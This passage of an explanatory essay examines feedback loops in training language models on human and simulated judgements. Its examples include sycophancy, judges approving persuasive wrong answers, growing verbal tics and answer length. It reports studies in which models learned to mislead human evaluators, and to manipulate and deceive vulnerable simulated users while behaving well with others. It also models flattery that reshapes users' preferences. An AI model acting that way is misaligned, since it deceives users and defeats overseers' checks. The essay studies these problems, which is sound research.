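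There is evidence that people like answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers made people trust, prefer and depend on AI models more. If the same is true of people who judge answers during training, boredom would not limit sycophancy the way it might limit a catchphrase. But a person who enjoys flattery from an assistant might still get tired of it after grading 500 flattering answers to other people's questions.

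### Finding a judge's errors and causing them

Judges can also do worse without changing. Suppose they approve 20% of wrong answers that are plainly argued and 70% of wrong answers that are persuasive. If a tenth of the policy's wrong answers are persuasive, the judges' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approve, is 25%. If training raises the persuasive share to six tenths, the rate doubles to 50%, even though every judge would still give any particular answer the same verdict.

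*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) attributes a result of this kind to an imperfect training reward, which the researchers concluded had taught their model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. To check, they also trained a model directly on correctness in question answering and programming, rewarding a program, for instance, only if it passed every test. The model's answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this training did not improve the model's explanations, and evaluators who found them unconvincing tended to mark themselves unsure.

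This result comes from human evaluators rather than a simulation. If developers showed judges the accurate but unconvincing answers in a later round and refitted a reward model to their choices, the model might again favour persuasive mistakes. This could happen even if the judges did not change, though more careful checking or better explanations could help.

The problem is harder to see when only some judges make the error. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users, which stood in for thumbs-up ratings in chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

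The reweighting formula shows how this could happen, since it applies to each prompt separately and a prompt can reveal who is asking. Suppose 1% of replies are manipulative at first, and these replies score 2 points higher than others with vulnerable users and 2 points lower with everyone else. At λ = 1, one round raises manipulation from 1% to 6.9% of replies to vulnerable users and lowers it to 0.14% for the rest. The overall rate falls to 0.27%, so a developer who checked only the average would think the problem was going away. After three rounds with resets, 80% of replies to vulnerable users would be manipulative.

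Real users may be harder or easier to manipulate than simulated ones, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this would happen in practice. The policy also found a vulnerability that the users already had, whereas a policy that changed its judges would give them a weakness or a taste they didn't have before.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes that second case. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes an action a in a state s, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. The reward function is usually fixed, but here it is R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ represents the person's current preferences, which can change and which the system can influence. The same event can then be good under one set of preferences and bad under another.

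Suppose users at first rate honest answers 1.0 and flattering ones 0.4, but one round of flattery changes their taste, so that they then rate flattering answers 1.2 and honest ones 0.6. Over ten rounds, constant honesty earns 10 points. Constant flattery earns 0.4 in the first round and 1.2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 11.2. A system that maximises the ratings users give at the time would therefore flatter them, even though the ten rounds of flattery are worth only 4 points by their original standards.

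Scoring everything by the original preferences would prevent this, but it would also penalise changes people welcome. Someone who learns statistics from an assistant may come to prefer answers with error bars, which they would once have found fussy. The 2024 paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases and argues that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. If the judges' standard changes, it is also less clear what target the loop is missing.

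A policy's incentive to influence its judges depends on how developers train it. When they optimise single answers against a fixed reward model, as in the reweighting formula, an answer gets no credit for changing anyone's later tastes. Any change in the judges is a side effect, although the next round will then reward whatever they have come to like. But if a user rates a whole conversation at the end, an early reply can earn credit by putting the user in a generous mood.

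Gauthier and colleagues proposed a correction for the policy's influence on the next reward model. If answers could also change the judges, a correction that included that effect would reward the policy for changing them in its own favour.

### Following the same judges

Experiments with people support several links in the feedback loop: people's standards shift with what they see, evaluators revise their criteria, exposure to a biased model makes people more biased, and evaluators approve persuasive mistakes. The evidence that a policy can learn to target vulnerable users comes from simulated users, and the account of a policy changing its judges' preferences is a formal model. None of these studies followed the same people through successive rounds of a model's training.

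Such a study would need to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of time. One group of judges could compare answers from each new version of the model while another compared answers from the first version throughout. At intervals, both groups would judge the same pairs of old answers. No judge should have seen these pairs before, because people may remember a pair and repeat their verdict to be consistent, as Shankar's participant did. If the two groups' verdicts on these pairs diverged, exposure to the newer answers would be the likely cause.

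Testing one feature would take fairly few judgements. If the first group's weight for "plot twist" fell from 0.3 to zero and the second group's stayed at 0.3, the text containing the phrase would win 50% of otherwise equal mixed pairs in the first group and 57% in the second. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 700 such judgements per group, or more if each person contributed many of them.

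## What has been observed in systems trained in rounds

A biased reward model can make a policy wordier or more flattering in a single round, so finding either trait in a trained system doesn't show that a feedback loop produced it. Better evidence would be a trait that keeps growing from one round to the next, but grows less when the answers people judge don't depend on earlier judgments. Developers could arrange this by having people compare answers from the first policy in every round.

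A feature's growth alone doesn't show that the changing answers contribute to it, because with resets a steady bias compounds even if the judges never read a later policy's answers. Only the comparison with an independent judged set can show whether the changing answers add to the growth, for instance because judges come to like the phrase. The feature could also grow more with the independent set, because judges who see the latest answers may catch a fault that early answers didn't reveal, as in the example of invented references.

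It also matters whether people made the judgements. Wolf et al. and Gauthier et al. used simulated judges, which can't get bored of a phrase or grow to like it, and which may have biases that people lack.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but with GPT-5.4 both users and staff noticed a bigger increase.

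ChatGPT users could select a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explain some of this, but training added to it. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. This compares mixed pairs, with a reward signal in place of a judge. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Because this figure counts datasets, not pairs, it doesn't show how often those outputs scored higher or by how much. It also doesn't show whether the reward favored the words themselves or the playfulness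 of the outputs that contained them.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But when OpenAI tracked the words over training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with them. The reweighting formula predicts no change in answers to other prompts because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns in one setting can affect its answers in others.

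OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself. Playful outputs earned rewards, some of them mentioned creatures, and the model mentioned creatures more often as training went on. Developers reused some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and this made the tic even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

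So the feature did grow over several generations of models. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 fell. Most of that fall probably reflects the change in prompts, because Nerdy had produced about 66% of the mentions, and removing it would cut the rate by that much even if the policy stayed the same. GPT-5.5 then launched without Nerdy and used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, which is the best evidence that the habit passed from one model to the next. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may have encouraged the habit again. OpenAI could have distinguished the two explanations by training a second copy of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, but it describes no such run.

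The account doesn't show that human raters liked the word. OpenAI doesn't say whether people's judgements went into the Nerdy reward, and the human reactions it describes were mostly amusement followed by concern. The loop in this case worked through the reuse of the model's outputs. People eventually interrupted it by removing the reward, filtering creature words out of the training data and, for GPT-5.5 in Codex, adding an instruction against mentioning goblins.

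### Users' reactions as a reward

Human feedback had a more direct role in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

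OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

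A small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives flattery −0.5 points and the thumbs signal gives it +1.0. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, flattery scores −0.05 overall and training slightly discourages it. At 40%, it scores +0.10 and training encourages it. Each signal's score for flattery stays the same, and no loop is involved.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the users' response. The user tests included thumbs ratings, so they partly checked the model against the same kind of signal used to train it.

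This is weak evidence of compounding. The thumbs ratings presumably came from people using earlier versions, so they were part of a loop, but the sycophancy appeared in a single update that also changed the reward. One round of training on a fixed set of ratings could have produced it. OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. Sycophancy measurements for each update would have shown whether the problem had been building up, but neither post includes them.

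The evidence about the reward itself is more controlled. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people attach to about one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy, giving the predicted reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

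In a comparison on live traffic, each version received at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the middle weight on Love and by 28% with the highest. The policy also became bubblier, and its helpfulness scores fell further as the weight increased. Training too hard for the reactions produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The farewells probably come from how people use the heart. Han and colleagues noticed that users often send a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so a goodbye predicts a heart even if the user is thanking the assistant for an earlier answer. Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in thumbs-up reactions to Meta's character chatbots. Users also tended to save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so a model trained on these reactions favoured wordy replies over questions. Nie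 and colleagues decided not to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning.

The experiment with Love reactions supports OpenAI's explanation, since a larger weight on users' reactions produced a larger side effect. But the experiment varied the weight, not the number of rounds.

### Longer answers at each iteration

The clearest measurements over successive rounds concern answer length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model for three rounds. The first round used existing pairs of answers from a public dataset. In later rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and a fixed reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings picked the better one, so no person judged the answers. They reset the reference model to the latest policy every round.

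They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

| | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, before any penalty | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
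| Round 2, with length penalty | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, with length penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, never penalised | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

Liu and colleagues give the final length-controlled win rate without the penalty as 12% in their discussion but 45.5% in their table of results. The difference between the 45.5% and the ordinary win rate is 12 points.

Answers grew by about 50% in the first round. If the run without the penalty also reached about 2,058 characters in that round, its answers grew by an average of 65% per round over the next two, so growth wasn't slowing down. The longer answers were better in some respects, since even the length-controlled win rate was well above its first-round level. But on two other benchmarks, the unpenalised policy did worse after three rounds than a policy trained for one round. It won 18.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard,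 compared with 22.1%, and scored 6.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.50.

The penalty works inside the training objective. For each pair, training tries to increase

log σ(m/λ + α × (winner's length − loser's length)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and m is how far the policy has raised the log-odds of the winner against the loser since the round began. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.02 per token, a token being a word or part of one. If the winner is 50 tokens longer, the length term is 1 and already accounts for some of the win, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. At the start of a round, a winner that is 50 tokens shorter than its rival pushes the policy 2.7 times as hard as one that is 50 tokens longer. The result is the same as deducting 0.02 points from an answer's score for every token.

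The length penalty kept answers at about 2,000 characters, the average for leading models on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues had left it out of the first round because answers were still shorter than that. The standard for a reasonable length therefore came from other models, which may be too wordy themselves.

Responses got longer over the rounds of this experiment, but it doesn't show that the changing set of judged responses caused the growth. The reward model was fixed and the reference was reset each round, so a reward model that consistently scored longer responses higher would be enough to produce it.

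In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied which models wrote the answers being ranked. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model for one round, using the same prompts and the same automatic ranker each time. The trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when the ranker had compared answers from a mixture of other models, and 2,198 characters, 35% more, when it had compared the model's own answers.

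That is close to the comparison needed to identify a loop, but the policy's own answers hadn't yet been through any selection. Two answers by the same policy were also much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.64 for the outside answers. Shen and colleagues suspect that this similarity causes the extra length, because direct preference optimization has to force apart two nearly identical answers, and the resulting updates are too large. If they are right, some of the growth comes from the training method, and better judges wouldn't prevent it.

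Their remedy weakens an update when the reference policy assigns a higher probability to the losing answer than to the winning one. Longer answers usually have lower probability, so this also acts partly as a length penalty. They found that iterated training made the length problem worse than a single round did, but their iterated runs involved more training steps, so the repetition may not have been the cause. The problem was generally smaller with stronger starting models.

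### Rounds with human judges

In an early case with human judges, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser that copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The original language model had sometimes copied, and the copied sentences were accurate, so training on the labellers' preference for accuracy could reinforce copying. In samples of 30 summaries, the researchers judged 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with six of the original model's summaries for each source.

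People preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Yet they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news. Starting from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries greatly reduced copying, to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Copying fell as we would expect from the covariance condition, because a policy that rarely copies produces fewer copies for selection to favour.

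In the same project, Ziegler and colleagues came close to testing for a loop when they compared ongoing collection with a fixed set of the same size, drawn from the original model's answers. The preference for ongoing collection was 71% on Reddit posts according to the paper's introduction, but 64% on Reddit and 65% on news according to the detailed results. They also describe the summaries from the policy trained on the fixed set as often inaccurate. That policy may therefore have copied less, since copied sentences usually stay true. If so, ongoing collection would have encouraged copying.

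There are reasons not to rely on this comparison besides the use of the same labellers for training and evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues note that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labels was expensive. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 comparisons beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Continuous collection also made it hard to check the labellers' work. By the time the team identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from their choices. The team recommended collecting judgements in separate batches, which is how later projects organised their rounds.

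Much of what Nie and colleagues report about Meta's character chatbots is evidence against runaway drift. The average reply stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens through all 15 versions. But they filtered their preference pairs by length and penalised overlong replies to stop endless repetition, so their results show that length growth can be avoided, but not what would have happened without these measures.

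Human annotators also judged later versions to be better, preferring the third version to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time and the seventh 46.2%. Spread over four updates, that gain is equivalent to each version beating the previous one about 52.3% of the time. In direct comparisons, the versions beat their predecessors between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, so small real improvements seem to have accumulated. The reward model overestimated these improvements, predicting win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%.

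This check is not fully independent, because the annotators worked in much the same way as those who supplied the training comparisons. Users' behaviour provides another check, and seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests. As in the project of Bai and colleagues, later rounds produced answers that people preferred, which would be hard to explain if feedback steadily worsened.

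Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. Engagement depth among active users fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. The team changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use fell in the next three versions.

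People monitoring a list of features found the problem and rewrote the judges' instructions. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting, but the ordinary comparisons had not been enough to correct this problem. Engagement would have been a poor early warning, because version 11 had one of the largest gains. Emoji use in the last version was still 238.5% higher than in the first.

An experiment on emojis suggests that part of the loop doesn't involve judges. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversation history in the prompts, since a chatbot tends to imitate the style of earlier turns. In prompts taken from real conversations, earlier versions of the chatbot had written many of those turns, so their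 habits could pass to the next version without anyone rewarding them. Hitchhiking could also explain the rise, because the reward model could still see the enthusiastic wording that often goes with emojis.

The chatbots had verbal tics too, including "OMG" and "mind blown". The team wrote a program to remove repetitive phrases from the fine-tuning examples and the prompts for reinforcement learning, and such phrases became 60% less common in live conversations. This fits OpenAI's view that reused text helps a tic persist, but removing a phrase from the examples would reduce it even without a feedback loop.

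### The missing experiment

These cases each provide part of the evidence for a loop.

| Case | Did the feature grow over rounds? | Was there an independent judged set? | Who judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins (OpenAI) | Yes, over model generations | No | A reward signal of unstated origin |
| Sycophancy (OpenAI) | Only one update reported | No | Users, among other signals |
| Farewells (Han and colleagues) | Tested reward weight, not rounds | No | Users |
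| Length (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | An AI model |
| Length (Shen and colleagues) | Yes, with more training steps | For one round | An AI model |
| Copying (Ziegler and colleagues) | Grew within one run | Yes, without repeated runs | People |
| Emojis (Nie and colleagues) | Rose, then fell after intervention | No | People |

A direct test would start several training runs from the same policy. Each round, people would compare the latest policy's answers in one group of runs and new samples from the original policy in the other. Both groups would use the same prompts, number of comparisons, selection strength, training steps and rule for the reference policy, and developers would refit the reward model every round.

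The same raters should judge answers for both groups, shuffled together without labels. Any change in the raters' tastes would then affect both groups equally, so a difference in the results would have to come from the judged sets. This deliberately excludes the effect of exposure on the raters.

Answers from the original policy would eventually become a poor guide to later answers, and the second group might go wrong just because its reward models hadn't been trained on anything similar. A third group could address this by using answers from unrelated models about as good as the current policy, so that the judges would see up-to-date answers that their own choices hadn't shaped. If "plot twist" spread faster in the first group than in the third, the likely reason would be feedback through the judged set.

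Developers could also train a policy once on all the second group's comparisons, with the combined selection strength of all the rounds, without collecting new judgements. If the phrase became as common as it did in the second group, the repeated rounds would have had no effect beyond stronger selection.

Before the experiment, the researchers should choose features to track, such as length and agreement with false beliefs. They should also search for any word whose frequency changes, because a list made in advance would miss unexpected words such as "goblins". Counting words takes little computation, and 10,000 answers are enough to measure a 2% rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, 95% of the time. Differences between runs would add more uncertainty, so each group needs several runs. Three runs in each of three groups, with five rounds of 10,000 comparisons, would take 450,000 comparisons,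 fewer than half the number Meta collected for Llama 2.

Finally, people not involved in training should compare the answers without knowing which run or round produced them. They would need time to check facts, and some pairs of answers should differ only in the feature under study. About 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference. If the phrase spread faster with fresh judged sets but this panel preferred answers without it, the loop would have increased a spurious feature. A panel preference for answers with the phrase would mean that the loop had increased something people wanted.

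## Where the comparison with proxy optimisation holds and where it fails

If "plot twist" spreads although an independent panel prefers answers without it, an obvious explanation is that the reward model's score was only a proxy for quality and training optimised it too far. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this kind of failure unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward model never fully captures what developers want. This explanation fits a single round well, but over many rounds it fits some cases and predicts the wrong outcome in others.

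### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. The usual version is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

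In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The definitions below follow the summaries in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so selection also favours whatever else affects the proxy | Some answers score well because they happen to be long |
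| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal breaks at extreme values | Longer answers were better up to 300 words, but training takes them to 3,000 |
| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding doesn't inform |
| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A policy pads its answers in order to fool the scorer |

Regressional error alone need not make anything worse. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

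Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, and quality keeps rising however hard training pushes. The normal distribution matters here. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, then among the top-scoring answers a higher score goes with lower quality.

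### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy against each proxy.

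They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

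If, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where α − β − β log d = 0, which gives d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. At this point the KL divergence is about 20, and the gold score has risen by 1.8 standard deviations. If training continues to a divergence of about 148, the whole gain is lost, though the proxy's score may still be rising.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by the proxy's scores was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, which got a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages. The gold model was also an imperfect standard, since it scored the pothole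 above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle.

Gao and colleagues link the loss reflected in α to regressional error and most of the loss reflected in β to extremal error. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at nearly the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. They thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial variant and warned against extrapolating their results to stronger models.

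Later work found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known flaw from the proxy isn't enough to prevent the problem.

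### What the comparison assumes

A single round of RLHF meets the conditions for this kind of failure. The reward model stays fixed, its scores differ from actual quality, and the policy update raises those scores. When Han and colleagues gave predicted "Love" reactions more weight, the reactions rose and helpfulness fell within one round.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a more general model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In this model, true utility depends on every feature of the world, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. If the proxy rises with each feature it includes, maximising it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

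In Neth's example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, the proxy counts only happiness, and any combination with 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20 is possible. Maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. So even in this example, maximising the proxy does harm only from some starting points.

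The comparison with proxy optimisation can fail over many rounds because the measure can change, the target can move or disappear, and a feature can spread without anything pushing its score up. One can nearly always make the comparison fit by calling something else the proxy. This wider reading of Goodhart's law is useful if a developer can use it to predict what will rise or when quality will fall, but it only provides a label for the damage if the proxy can't be identified until the damage is visible.

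### When developers re-estimate the measure

Optimising against a fixed proxy of the kind Gao and colleagues studied eventually lowers quality. Refitting the proxy can prevent this. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, long training did much less damage in the fourth round than in the first, as long as the policy restarted each round.

Gao and colleagues had derived a formula for this case. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β are the same in every round, the final gold score is

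R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With the values used above and d = 4.5, splitting the training into four rounds raises the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. The formula can't hold for many rounds, because it makes the best achievable gain proportional to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expected a limit, and Wolf and colleagues found that most methods improved little after the third round.

Under this formula, refitting does not change regressional error, but only because α is held constant. With resets, independent errors partly cancel, so refitting should reduce regressional error too.

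A broader reading of Goodhart's law accounts for these results well. Each refit produces a new proxy, and the danger comes from the amount of optimisation between refits. Developers can measure and limit that amount.

The comparison is harder to apply to the loop of Gauthier and colleagues that settled on equal amounts of detail and flattery. The reward model scored the final answer correctly, so a developer looking for the usual warning sign, a score that has diverged from quality, would find nothing wrong. The errors were in the scores of answers that the policy no longer gave. We can still call those scores a bad proxy, but performative stability is a more exact description because it explains why collecting more data from the same policy doesn't help.

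*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) argues that performative prediction is distinct from Goodhart's law because predictions can change the world without anyone manipulating a measure, as when drivers respond to a traffic forecast. The lack of manipulation separates it from the adversarial variant of the law, but not from the other three variants, which don't involve manipulation either. The flattery example is a better argument for keeping the two ideas separate.

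### When the target moves

In the earlier example, the share of "plot twist" settles at 30% because judges tire of it, whereas under a fixed proxy it would keep rising towards 100%.

A developer could still treat the target as fixed by assuming that judges always wanted variety, so that an answer's value depends on what they have read before. This helps only if the developer already knows how quickly people tire of a repeated phrase. Without that knowledge, the developer can only explain the ratings afterwards, by saying that judges wanted variety if the ratings fell or that they came to love the phrase if the ratings rose.

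Goodhart's original remark was about a regularity that breaks down because someone relies on it. It fits some of these cases better than the later theory of proxies does. If judges' approval tracks accuracy at first, but reading thousands of confident answers makes them less suspicious of confidence, then using approval to steer the policy has weakened the link between approval and accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the gold model gave the same answer the same score throughout.

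This reading requires a fixed standard, such as accuracy. There may be no such standard when users' tastes change. In the earlier example of users who learned to enjoy flattery, constant flattery scored higher than honesty on their changing ratings but lower on their original ones. Goodhart's law can describe this as a loss only after someone has decided that the original ratings are the correct standard.

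### When repeated choice samples instead of maximising

Someone who repeatedly chooses the better of two options may not end up with the best one, even with fixed tastes and unlimited rounds. Sanborn and Griffiths based an experiment on this in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. A computer keeps a current item, proposes a random change to it, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule. If the rule is right, the resulting chain of items visits each item in proportion to its probability in the target distribution.

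Sanborn and Griffiths had people take over the accepting and rejecting. A person sees the current item and a proposed one and picks between them, and the winner becomes the current item. Suppose people pick the proposal with probability

value of proposal / (value of proposal + value of current item).

This is the Bradley-Terry rule again, with each value equal to exp(score). If proposals are equally likely in either direction, the chain visits items in proportion to their value. For two items with values 3 and 1, it spends 75% of its time on the better one, however long it runs.

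In a loop that resets its reference, starting from even odds with λ = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the better item by 3. Its share rises from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96%, 99% and, after five rounds, 99.6%. The people choosing are as noisy as they are in the chain. The results differ because the chain gives the worse item a fresh chance at every step, while the resetting loop offers it less and less often.

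RLHF with a fixed reference policy behaves like sampling rather than maximising. With even odds in the reference policy, the same two items and λ = 1, the reweighting formula gives the better item a 75% probability after both one round and twenty. Whether repeated feedback samples or maximises therefore depends partly on whether developers keep the reference fixed, which they may decide for other reasons.

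To check that people can drive such a chain, Sanborn and Griffiths taught volunteers to tell farmed fish, whose heights clustered around an average, from ocean fish, which could be any height. The volunteers then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. Among the 40 whose data the researchers kept, the chains centred on about the farmed fish's average height. They kept a spread of heights around it, usually somewhat wider than in training, whereas a process that maximised would have ended up with one ideal fish.

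People often choose more consistently than the simple rule implies. Raising each value to a power γ allows for this, and γ has the same role as λ. With γ = 2, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the better item, giving it a 90% share. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) showed that pooling opinions has a similar effect. Their participants moved a slider to make a colour match a word such as "lavender", and each result went to the next person. Passing on the average of ten people's settings, instead of one person's, produced colours that other people rated as better matches.

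Pooling judgments can sharpen preferences in RLHF too. If one judge picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of five independent judges picks it about 90% of the time. A developer who trained only on majority verdicts would roughly double the gap between the two answers' reward scores, along with any extra score for an unwanted feature.

Sampling and maximising lie on a continuous range, so sampling can fairly be called weak optimisation, and Goodhart's law can apply to it in that sense. But the comparison is misleading about the effect of time, because further rounds don't increase the optimisation pressure once the chain has settled.

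Iterated learning is another kind of repetition, and it needs no judge. Each person learns a language from the previous learner's sentences, then produces sentences for the next. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed learners who start with a prior (expectations about which languages are likely) and update it by the rules of probability.

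Suppose there are two dialects, learners lean towards dialect A by 60 to 40, and each hears one sentence that reveals the teacher's dialect correctly 80% of the time. If learners choose a dialect at random according to their updated beliefs, the share of A speakers settles at 60%, matching the prior, whatever dialect the first speaker used. If they always choose the dialect they think most likely, they follow the sentence every time and the share settles at 50%. But if the sentence is right only 55% of the time, these learners choose A whatever they hear, so everyone ends up speaking it.

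When developers fine-tune a model on its predecessor's outputs, habits that come easily to the model could spread in the same way. OpenAI found creature words in the examples it reused, so this may have contributed to the goblins. The theory is only a rough guide, because language models don't learn exactly like either kind of learner and OpenAI's account also includes a reward. It wouldn't help to call the model's prior a "proxy", because nobody was using it to measure anything.

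### When features rise without a score

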